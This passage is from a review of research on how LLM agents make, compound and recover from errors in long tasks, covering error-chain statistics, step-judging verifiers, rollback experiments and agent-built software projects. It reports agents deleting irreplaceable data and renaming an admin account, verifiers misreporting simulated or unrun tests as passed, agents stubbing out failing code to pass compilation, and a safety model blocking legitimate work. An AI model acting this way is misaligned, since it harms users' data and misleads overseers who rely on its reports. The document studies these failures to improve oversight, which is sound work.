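A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it leads the task away from a solution. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect; unrelated to the Weibull κ), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it occurred. A run recovers if it solves the task despite a mistake. Read literally, the paper's third condition requires that no path to a solution remains. That would rule out recovery, so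 the annotators must have applied it more loosely. The team released TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps drawn from this material, to test whether a judge can find the first mistake.

### Strings of errors

In software engineering, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

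Let b be the chance that another wrong step follows a wrong one. A string of errors reaches a second step with chance b, a third with chance b², and so on, if only the latest step matters. Its average length is then

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b),

or about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal work. Overall, 4.3% of software steps and 10.9% of terminal steps are wrong. If errors were independent at those rates, the average string would be only 1.04 and 1.12 steps long.

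When errors come in strings, they affect fewer runs than the same number of scattered errors would, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how many runs contain a mistake. At 10.9% per step, the compounding formula predicts that about 3% of 30-step terminal runs contain no errors, but annotators found none in 55% of the terminal runs. For software runs, the formula predicts 27%, and the actual share is 54%.

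One mistake can lead to another, because an agent builds on a false assumption or because errors in its context make further errors more likely, as in the running-sum test. But hard tasks also produce many errors per run, even if none causes the next. Runs with at least one mistake contain about three wrong steps on average in software engineering and between seven and eight in terminal work. If those errors fell at random within these runs, the chance that a wrong step is followed by another would be roughly 10% in software engineering and 20% to 25% in terminal work. The measured rates are far higher, so differences between runs with and without mistakes can't fully explain them. Differences in difficulty among the runs with mistakes, or between parts of a run, could explain some of the rest.

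The labelling may also have lengthened the strings of errors. To label a failed run, Li and colleagues started from the failing test and traced the causes back, step by step, to the origin. This is a sensible way to find a chain of errors, but it may mark steps that an annotator reading forwards would have let pass. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result that doesn't depend on such labels. The coding agent SWE-agent, running GPT-4, eventually gets 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit has failed. Here too, the edits that fail at first are probably the harder ones.

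An agent can return to taking correct steps without recovering from its earlier mistake. In terminal work, a correct step follows a wrong one 42% of the time, but only 19% of the runs with a mistake solve the task. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong file can then write correct code that fails because it needs that file.

Rahman and colleagues also had a language model classify each mistake as fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A harness that only rejects invalid commands will therefore often catch a consequence of an earlier mistake without correcting the false belief that led to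 it. These classifications are less reliable than the step labels, since agreement with a second model on which mistakes were fresh was only moderate (kappa = 0.64).

### Tests and error messages as verifiers

Judging by their written reasoning, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. The paper attributes the difference to the tests in software projects. A failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the agent never works out what it did wrong. According to the paper, an agent in a terminal can see that something is wrong but has no comparable way to find and confirm a fix.

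| | Software engineering | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a string of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Solved, among runs with a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved, among runs with no marked mistake | about 78% | about 52% |
| Solved, when the agent noticed its mistake | 76% | 18% |
| Solved, when it did not notice | 76% | 16% |

The two sets of tasks differ in more than feedback. The fourth row, which follows from the paper's counts, shows that even without a marked mistake, terminal runs succeed much less often than software engineering runs. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because a mistake goes with a drop in success rate of about six percentage points in software engineering and 33 in terminal work. Mistakes on hard tasks may also be more serious, and better feedback wouldn't make those easy to repair.

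It is also doubtful that a terminal gives poor feedback, since it prints error messages and lets an agent write and run its own checks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a hand analysis of successful runs on 36 terminal tasks. In 39% to 44% of those runs, the agent had hit an error, diagnosed it and repaired it. The paper's claim would be more plausible if it were narrowed to where the tests come from. A software repository often comes with tests that somebody else wrote, whereas a terminal agent may have to write its own and can build its misunderstanding into them.

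Noticing a mistake made almost no difference within either field. When the runs are pooled, noticing appears to do harm, because most of the agents that noticed were working on terminal tasks, where success was rare anyway. Noticing could still help, since agents may mainly notice the mistakes that do the most damage. The measure is also crude, because a model judged only whether the agent's later reasoning ever acknowledged the mistake. An agent that corrected its code without mentioning the mistake would count as having overlooked it. Rahman and colleagues call their rate of overlooked mistakes a lower bound, but for this reason it could equally be too high.

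Agents that do operate a graphical screen often recover from their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by such agents and by agents browsing the web. The agents recovered from 725 of them, in 172 cases without any visible sign of having recognised the error. The recovery rate was 55% on desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the 19% for terminal work, because Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent has removed that obstacle, even if it doesn't finish the task. They do show that agents outside software engineering aren't generally stuck after a mistake. Smaller models do worse, and *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps in conversations that involved tools.

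The timing of feedback may matter more than the amount. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies graphical tasks that span several applications. In 602 of its 619 failed runs, the error became evident before the recording ended, but in 60% of those 602, the evidence first appeared at the final step. To recover at that point, the agent would have to reopen work it had treated as finished. Running a test after every edit gives the same information one step after the mistake.

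Software feedback does not always help agents recover from mistakes. When Li and colleagues varied how many steps agents were allowed, success rose quickly up to about 40 steps and then levelled off. GPT-5 resolved 47% of tasks with a limit of 40 steps and the same share with 150 or more, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 38% to 42%. Agents that had settled on a wrong hypothesis mostly spent the extra steps on searches and trial edits without revising it.

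An experiment could separate the effect of feedback from that of task difficulty by running one agent on the same tasks with and without error messages and tests. None of these studies did that, and Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on the contrast between fields as "directional". The records support the view that outside checks help agents recover, but the gap between 72% and 19% does not measure how much they help.

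### Failures that give no signal

Across all fields, agents that made a first mistake failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The last step looks correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs according to the paper's text, or 83.5% according to its figure. These percentages are high partly because of the paper's definitions. In about 43% of all failed runs, annotators could find no single decisive mistake, and the failure seems to have built up from several weak decisions. These runs have no step marked wrong, so their last step counts as correct. Without them, the share is roughly 40% in software engineering and just under 80% in terminal work. Reading a file or printing a result also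 can't count as a mistake, and agents often end on such a step.

The runs without a turning point are a problem for any step-by-step check. Suppose the checkout agent picks a slightly awkward design, tests it a little too lightly and leaves an unusual type of order for later. A verifier might reasonably accept each decision, and the finished repair could still fail. The per-step error rate has no clear meaning for such a run, because no single step caused the failure. A check on the whole result can still reject the repair.

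Checks on the result also miss unsafe actions taken during a run. A safety audit of the runs flagged 65 such actions, including overwriting files and deleting databases, and the agent could not undo three quarters of them. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader still scored the task as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them.

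### Why judges rarely find the first mistake

If agents seldom catch their own mistakes, another model might catch them. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the complete record of each failed run in TRAVERSE and asked them to identify the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The models were often close, with GPT-5.5 coming within three steps of the right one in about half the runs.

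The first mistake is hard to identify because it is often a reasonable-looking assumption, while the invalid commands that follow from it are easy to see. The judge must also decide what the agent could have known at the time, even though the rest of the record shows how the run turned out. Longer runs also have more steps to choose from. Science runs with a mistake average about 12 steps, and the best judge found the first mistake in 63% of them, though science runs differ from the others in subject as well as length. Some of the misses may also reflect doubtful labels, since human annotators didn't always agree on the step.

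Judges sometimes report that a failed run contains no mistake at all. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 68% of the failed runs and 83% of the correct ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a run is correct by only 1.2. GPT-5.5 accepted 18% of the failed runs and 45% of the correct ones, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. (The acceptance rates follow from the paper's figures for precision and recall.)

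The judges' best F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, is 88% on the terminal runs in TRAVERSE and 70% on the software runs. A judge that rejected every run would score 86% and 68%. The paper concludes that judges detect failure much more reliably in terminal work, but three quarters of the terminal runs are failures, which raises the F1 score even of a judge that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 comes close to rejecting every terminal run, since it turns down about 80% of the correct ones and accepts only 2% of the failed ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a run is correct by about nine, but an agent would need many attempts to get it.

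*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on shorter runs. It covers 1,000 runs, with 8,509 labelled steps, on tasks such as answering questions by searching the web and handling customers' requests. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, correctly located the first error in 65.8% of runs. That score includes credit for recognising runs without an error, so it is easier to achieve than the TRAVERSE score. The judges tended to be too lenient and had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that was worth trying but found nothing.

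Agents can also look more reliable per step than they are. Of the five that Fan and colleagues recorded, the smallest, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to accumulate errors. Steps that depend on an earlier error are also labeled wrong until the agent corrects it, so an agent that continues after a mistake gets a higher error rate than one that stops, even if both were equally likely to make the first mistake.

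### Scout, a verifier trained on labelled mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, to do the judging. Its training data was 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. They first had Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation for each step's label and trained Scout to reproduce these explanations. Then Scout wrote its own, and they used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the human labels.

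Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout, the verifier, from approving every step. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Approving everything gives R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. The average of the two would be 0.5 even though Scout had caught no errors, so the team used the product R_c × R_i, which is 0. For a failed run, this product supplies 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout identifies the run as failed.

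When Scout is used, an agent makes several complete attempts at a task and Scout picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. The table compares this method with a single attempt, made by Claude Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attempts to choose from | Single attempt | Scout chooses | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
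| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | not reported | not reported |

The gain on Terminal-Bench removes almost half the failures, but that is only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain is 12 tasks out of 500. It is half as large when compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8% in single attempts, and choosing with Gemini 3 Flash does nearly as well as choosing with Scout. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which probably helps explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The result on BixBench is small but interesting because Scout had no training on scientific tasks.

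These gains may not come from finding the first mistake. Scout chooses a run by estimating how likely the whole run is to be correct, and a verifier could do that well without locating the mistakes in the other runs. Scout also doesn't help an agent recover, because it evaluates the attempts only after they end. The agent has to complete three, five or sixteen full runs to submit one. Scout's effect on the shape of the survival curve is unknown, because success rates for a whole benchmark don't show whether it helps more on long tasks than on short ones.

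AgentProcessBench tests more directly whether judging individual steps helps a model choose a correct attempt. On questions from GAIA, which require web research, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose among eight attempts at each question. It picked a correct one 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it thought successful. At least one attempt was correct on 77.4% of the questions. The reported percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the improvement is about four questions. The improvement disappeared when the judge labelled each step without regard to earlier errors.

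### Newer agents in a survival game

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents into a shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent controlled a character that had to eat, make tools, build a shelter and explore dungeons. The agents all used the same harness, with models including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are much newer than those in TRAVERSE.

Nearly all agents recovered from errors that the game made explicit. Every agent that starved found food again. Every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 rejections. Only one agent failed to recover after running short of materials or losing a fight. This is a generous test of recovery, because an agent has seven hours to succeed once and the number of failed attempts doesn't count against it. A rejected building site also leaves the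 world unchanged, so the agent can try elsewhere.

The agents did worse when they got no signal that something was missing. A complete shelter has 37 parts, and the game's guide explains on the same page how to fit a door lock, which takes two pieces of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished all 37 parts, and three of them also fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other activities once the counter reached 37 out of 37. Similarly, 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and most of the cohort never got past the first dungeon floor.

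Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents' attention on the shelter, and that the agents lost track of the lock, which had no counter, over hundreds of intervening actions. That fits the two cases, but there was only one run, and an agent told only to play its character may have decided that a lock wasn't worth the trouble. If the agents did forget, better recovery would not have helped them, because no error ever appeared. Adding the lock to the counter as a 38th part would probably have been enough.

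## Failed runs that contained evidence of their own errors

An agent can also miss a mistake when it has the evidence in front of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues, describes such a run in a simulated software company. An agent running Amazon's Nova Pro had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, through the company chat, for the address of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account, and it changed the name on that account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex. When its guesses at the address failed, it sent a message beginning "Hi Alex" to another colleague, Mike Chen. It then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex's reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

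The user list now showed two people called Alex Turner, and the message's header showed that it had gone to Mike Chen. The agent could have found its mistake without another test by comparing what it believed with what was on the screen. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its history would not have helped much, because the account would still have been renamed.

### Evidence that nobody used

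To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues studied 95 other failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task. Most of the tasks are questions that need web research. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialised agents, produced 29 of the runs, and CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts, produced 59. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form according to a written protocol. Its main task was to find the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

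In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the final symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all the failed runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, for instance by giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, after which the tool reported success. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team of experts a garbled or different task instead of the real question.

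In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), they either had the evidence in their input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

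A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, usually by the agent that had made the error or by its orchestrator. The typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same loop returned in another form. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

That last result follows largely from how the study chose its cases. Every run had failed, and the protocol looks for a fault that led to the failure, so it could hardly pick one that the agent had fully repaired. The agents did repair other errors. In 11 runs, Claude chose a fault later than the step human annotators had marked as decisive, mostly because the agent had fixed the marked error. The 88% therefore doesn't measure the chance that an agent will ignore evidence. Estimating that would require a sample that includes successful runs.

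Claude also read each record knowing that the run had failed, and a contradiction may be much easier to see in hindsight. The researchers report checking by hand only the 11 runs in which Claude's chosen fault came later than the human label, and they have no measure of how often a human annotator would agree with Claude's forms. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of the cases where one existed. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 forms it completed, one of which concerned a run that had reached the right answer. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so the agents in those runs had less opportunity to use the information they had.

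### Which controls could have caught the errors

For each run, Claude also judged which controls would have both detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected. More than one control could apply.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
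| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule that stops a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | 0 |

A task contract records the goal, the limits and the evidence needed to show completion before work starts, and later plans can't change it. In the company chat, a contract that ruled out edits to the user directory would have prevented the renaming. Re-checking a belief means looking again at the file, page or database behind it before acting on it. In the checkout repair, the agent would reopen the tax function before editing the files that call it, rather than rely on its summary from 30 steps earlier.

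Requiring a recorded source for each result guards against made-up results. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to test a repair to a plotting library. Its script opened a window that a person had to operate, and printed only a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem was solved, but admitted at the end of its report that the output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for running the test and closed the task. A harness that required a record of the test before accepting that it had been run would have kept the task open.

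These percentages are judgements about old runs, and nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place. An independent judge is counted as "reaching" an error if the evidence was there to read, whether or not a real judge would have rejected the work. Even the best judges in Rahman and colleagues' tests located the first mistake in under a third of failed software and terminal runs. So the 74% figure is closer to an upper limit than to an expected benefit.

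*VeriHarness* (2026) provides some experimental support for judges that look things up. It gives a workspace and tools for finding evidence to a verifier that runs on the same underlying model as the agent it checks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles, choosing among several attempts and revising the result scored 6.7 points higher than a single attempt on one benchmark of long office tasks and 8.9 points higher on another. The comparison combines the effects of extra attempts, better checking and revision, so it doesn't show how much the evidence alone contributes.

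Agents left to themselves do little checking and do it late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) measured the share of an agent's output that went to verification. The group of runs with the smallest share had a pass rate of 36%, compared with 74% for the group with the largest. This may be partly because a run that is going badly has little finished work to verify.

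Checkpoints come last in the table because saving a state does not detect errors. Claude judged separately that restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

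### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

The recovery model from the same paper can be used to calculate what such controls could do over a long run. In the model, a run is clean while it contains no error and contaminated otherwise. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance (q) of picking up an error, while a contaminated run has a chance r of recovering and a 5% chance (b) of failing. Setting r to 25% raises survival at 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

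Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard is b times m, where m is the contaminated share of the surviving runs. Every run starts clean, which puts both m and the hazard at zero. After one more step, the contaminated runs amount to q(1 − m) + (1 − r − b)m of the previous survivors, and 1 − bm of those survivors are left. The share stops changing when the first quantity divided by the second equals m. Writing h for the hazard bm, this condition becomes

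h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0,

and the smaller solution is the long-run hazard:

h = ½ [(q + r + b) − √((q + r + b)² − 4qb)].

With r = 0.25, q + r + b is 0.33, the hazard h is about 0.0046 per step, and about 9% of surviving runs are contaminated at any time. With r = 0, the hazard is 0.03 per step and 60% of surviving runs are contaminated.

The full survival curve for r = 0.25 is

S(n) = 1.014 × 0.9954^n − 0.014 × 0.6746^n.

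The second term is negligible after ten steps, leaving an ordinary exponential. Survival halves every 150 steps instead of every 23, so recovery slows the decay without changing its form.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Long-run hazard per step | Survival at 100 steps | 50% horizon (steps) | Survival at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 11% | 44 | about 0 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 31% | 63 | 0.0003% |
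| 25% | 0.46% | 64% | 153 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.26% | 77% | 268 | 7% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 87% | 476 | 23% |

If errors occur at a low rate q per step and a share g of them is eventually repaired, the hazard is roughly q(1 − g). Most of the benefit therefore comes from repairing the last few errors. Repairing 30% of errors lengthens a long horizon by a factor of about 1.4, while repairing 90% lengthens it tenfold.

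Survival also overstates success, because a run can reach its last step with an error still in it. At 100 steps and r = 0.25, 64% of runs survive but only 58% are clean, meaning they end with no unrepaired error. Of the 95 failed runs in the study, 72 ended this way, with a wrong output, and 23 gave no answer. If success requires a clean finish, even a one-step task fails 3% of the time, with or without recovery, because there is no later step to repair the error in. A ten-step task ends clean 88% of the time with recovery and 74% without it. High reliability on short tasks therefore requires a final check as well as gradual recovery.

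### What would change the form of the tail

The tail is exponential because the rates are fixed, and adding more kinds of error with their own fixed rates would not generally change that. For example, if a fifth of errors could never be repaired, the long-run hazard would rise from 0.46% to about 0.94%, but the tail would still be exponential.

If recovery improves during the run, the curve departs from an exponential for a while. An agent might write more tests as it works, or learn which error messages matter. If r rises from 5% to 95%, the hazard falls from about 1.3% to 0.15% per step. But r can't exceed 100%, and the model still allows an error to become fatal at the next step, so the hazard can't fall below roughly q × b, or 0.15%. Once it levels off there, the tail is exponential again.

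The tail changes permanently only if errors keep becoming rarer or less dangerous. Suppose that after step 100 the chance b falls in inverse proportion to the step number, from 5% to 0.5% at step 1,000. This could happen if the agent saves more and more finished work where later mistakes can't damage it. With r = 0.25, about 30% of the runs that had not failed by step 100 would reach step 1,000, and about 30% of those would reach step 10,000. If b stayed at 5%, fewer than 2% would reach step 1,000 and practically none would reach step 10,000.

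The limited evidence points the other way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that accuracy per step declines and that agents rarely recover after an error. If r falls as the context fills up, the tail drops faster than an exponential with the initial rates. A curve pooled across tasks can still flatten, with a Weibull κ below 1, because the runs that survive longer come from easier tasks.

Researchers can estimate rates like these from recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this type to agents' records and warns that the results are meaningful only if the data support the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. That assumption is doubtful here, because an error the agent made 50 steps ago and has built on since is probably harder to repair than a new one.

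### Experiments with checkpoints and rollback

A few experiments have changed the recovery rate directly. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the conversation and the files in the agent's working directory at every decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, write a note about what it has learned, and resume from there with the files and conversation restored and the note added.

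They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement that it has not met. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row that fail on the same requirement, and there is no other limit on steps. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
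| Continue, with a safety model that can block each action | 34.1% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| Rewind files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Rewind files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind the conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the conversation did worse than not rewinding. It leaves the agent with a history that no longer matches its files, and the same mismatch did harm when Pakhomov and colleagues edited agents' histories. Rewinding without a note also did worse than continuing, which fits the view that a restored agent tends to repeat its plan. The safety model was the only control that checked every action before it was carried out. It looks for dangerous actions rather than mistakes, and it nearly halved the success rate by blocking some legitimate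 actions. It made no clear difference with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

In one task, rewinding to a checkpoint worked better than continuing or restarting. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. A wrong setting overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that continued couldn't recreate the originals exactly. The agent that restarted got them back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in all 26 attempts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, changed the setting and finished.

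Zhuang and colleagues measured recovery by taking 50 runs that had already failed five times on the same requirement and resuming each one twice from identical copies. Agents that could only continue solved 8% of these tasks, and agents that could rewind solved 30%. These cases were selected for being hard, so rewinding may well repair a larger share of ordinary errors.

The tasks also favour rewinding. They are designed so that doing the work in the wrong order makes it fail, and many involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse. On all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, rewinding raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks. The system restores files, but it can't undo a network request or a payment. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the outside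 action in 53% of trials.

In those experiments, the agent learned from a program that its work was wrong. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model that acts also reviews the run instead, either when the agent asks or after an interval of four to eight steps, and decides whether to go back to an earlier state. On simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without recovery, 70.5% with written lessons only, 69.4% with rollback only and 76.8% with both.

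More frequent intervention did not help. Reviewing at fixed intervals led to more reviews and more rollbacks, but the agent succeeded only 69.0% of the time. An older method that rolled back about three times per task instead of once lowered success to 53.5%. In the three-state model, a mistaken rollback discards clean work and gives the agent new chances to make errors, so rolling back can raise q as well as r.

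Yu and colleagues report no results by task length. Zhuang and colleagues divided their tasks into three groups by how long the agent's run was when it could only continue. Rewinding beat the best alternative by a modest margin in the group with the shortest runs and by a much larger one in the other two. But runs also get long when the agent is stuck, so the grouping partly sorts tasks by how much they need a rewind.

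Even with a neutral measure of length, a gap that widens with length would not show that the curve had changed shape. Halving a constant hazard from 1% to 0.5% per step only stretches the curve, yet it raises success from 90% to 95% on ten-step tasks and from 37% to 61% on hundred-step tasks. To distinguish a stretch from a change in shape, an experiment would have to fix the task lengths in advance and compare the 80% and 50% horizons with and without rewinding.

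## Long software projects checked by test suites

Two engineers at Anthropic have described projects on which teams of agents worked, for 11 days in one case and two weeks in the other. Neither account includes a step count, so neither gives a per-step error rate. In both, the relevant unit is a piece of work, such as one file to translate or one failing test to repair.

### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

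Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and its team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by memory that was freed twice or not at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the whole program into Rust in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

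He asked for a translation that kept the old structure, so that each new file corresponded to an old one. He first spent about three hours with Claude working on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and had agents work out when the program could free each piece of memory. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

The work used about 50 workflows, each a loop over a list of items. For each item, one Claude did the work, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 Claudes worked in four separate copies of the code. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found a bug in code that had compiled without an error. The code handed memory to a library for later release and then released it immediately, so the library would have freed it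 a second time.

| Check | How often it ran | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude reviewers | On every change, before it entered the shared code | Faults such as memory freed twice |
| Rust compiler | At the start of each round of repairs | About 16,000 errors once all the files existed |
| Tests on the work machine | About 100 random test files per round | Crashes and wrong results |
| Full test suite on six platforms | In 135 builds over about six days | At first, failures in 972 test files |

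Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same suite can test either version. On Linux it makes about 1.39 million comparisons. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms together, after passing on some of them earlier and then failing again. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, tried the program himself, and merged the new code. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

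Sumner played a considerable part himself. Two minutes into the main translation, the agents began to undo one another's work with version-control commands, and he had to change their instructions. Later, when their goal was to get the code to compile, they replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours. He generally corrected the workflow rather than the code, which kept the same mistake from recurring in hundreds of other files.

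Some faults passed all the checks. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion (a statement that checks an assumption) also registered a file for reloading. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust left it out of released ones, so the feature worked for developers and failed for some users. The reviewers compared the old and new code side by side, which is a poor way to catch such differences. In another case, a placeholder value that nobody had replaced cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

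One test also produced a false rejection. It gave Bun 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version ran out of working memory on them. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the input correctly, so it failed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the translated version since June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program installed on his own machine (Willison, 2026).

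### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions, for the C language. They wrote it from scratch without internet access. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of Rust could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

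No agent directed the others. Each session started in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions. The agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and removed the claim. A loop then started a new session. The agents also kept progress notes for later sessions.

Agents could waste hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent had its own fixed sample. If a change breaks a single test, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of containing that test, but 16 such samples together have an 81% chance, so the team would often notice a fault that the agent responsible had missed. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini added an automatic check to prevent this.

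An independent reference program mattered most for the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test, but the kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by building most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files causing the failure were among those built with GCC. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Halving the set of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 100 in about seven builds.

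GCC thus located errors as well as detecting them. Locating errors was a task language models did poorly when Rahman and colleagues asked them to find the first mistake in a failed run. GCC also let each agent work on a different bug. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler built two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He writes that the task verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

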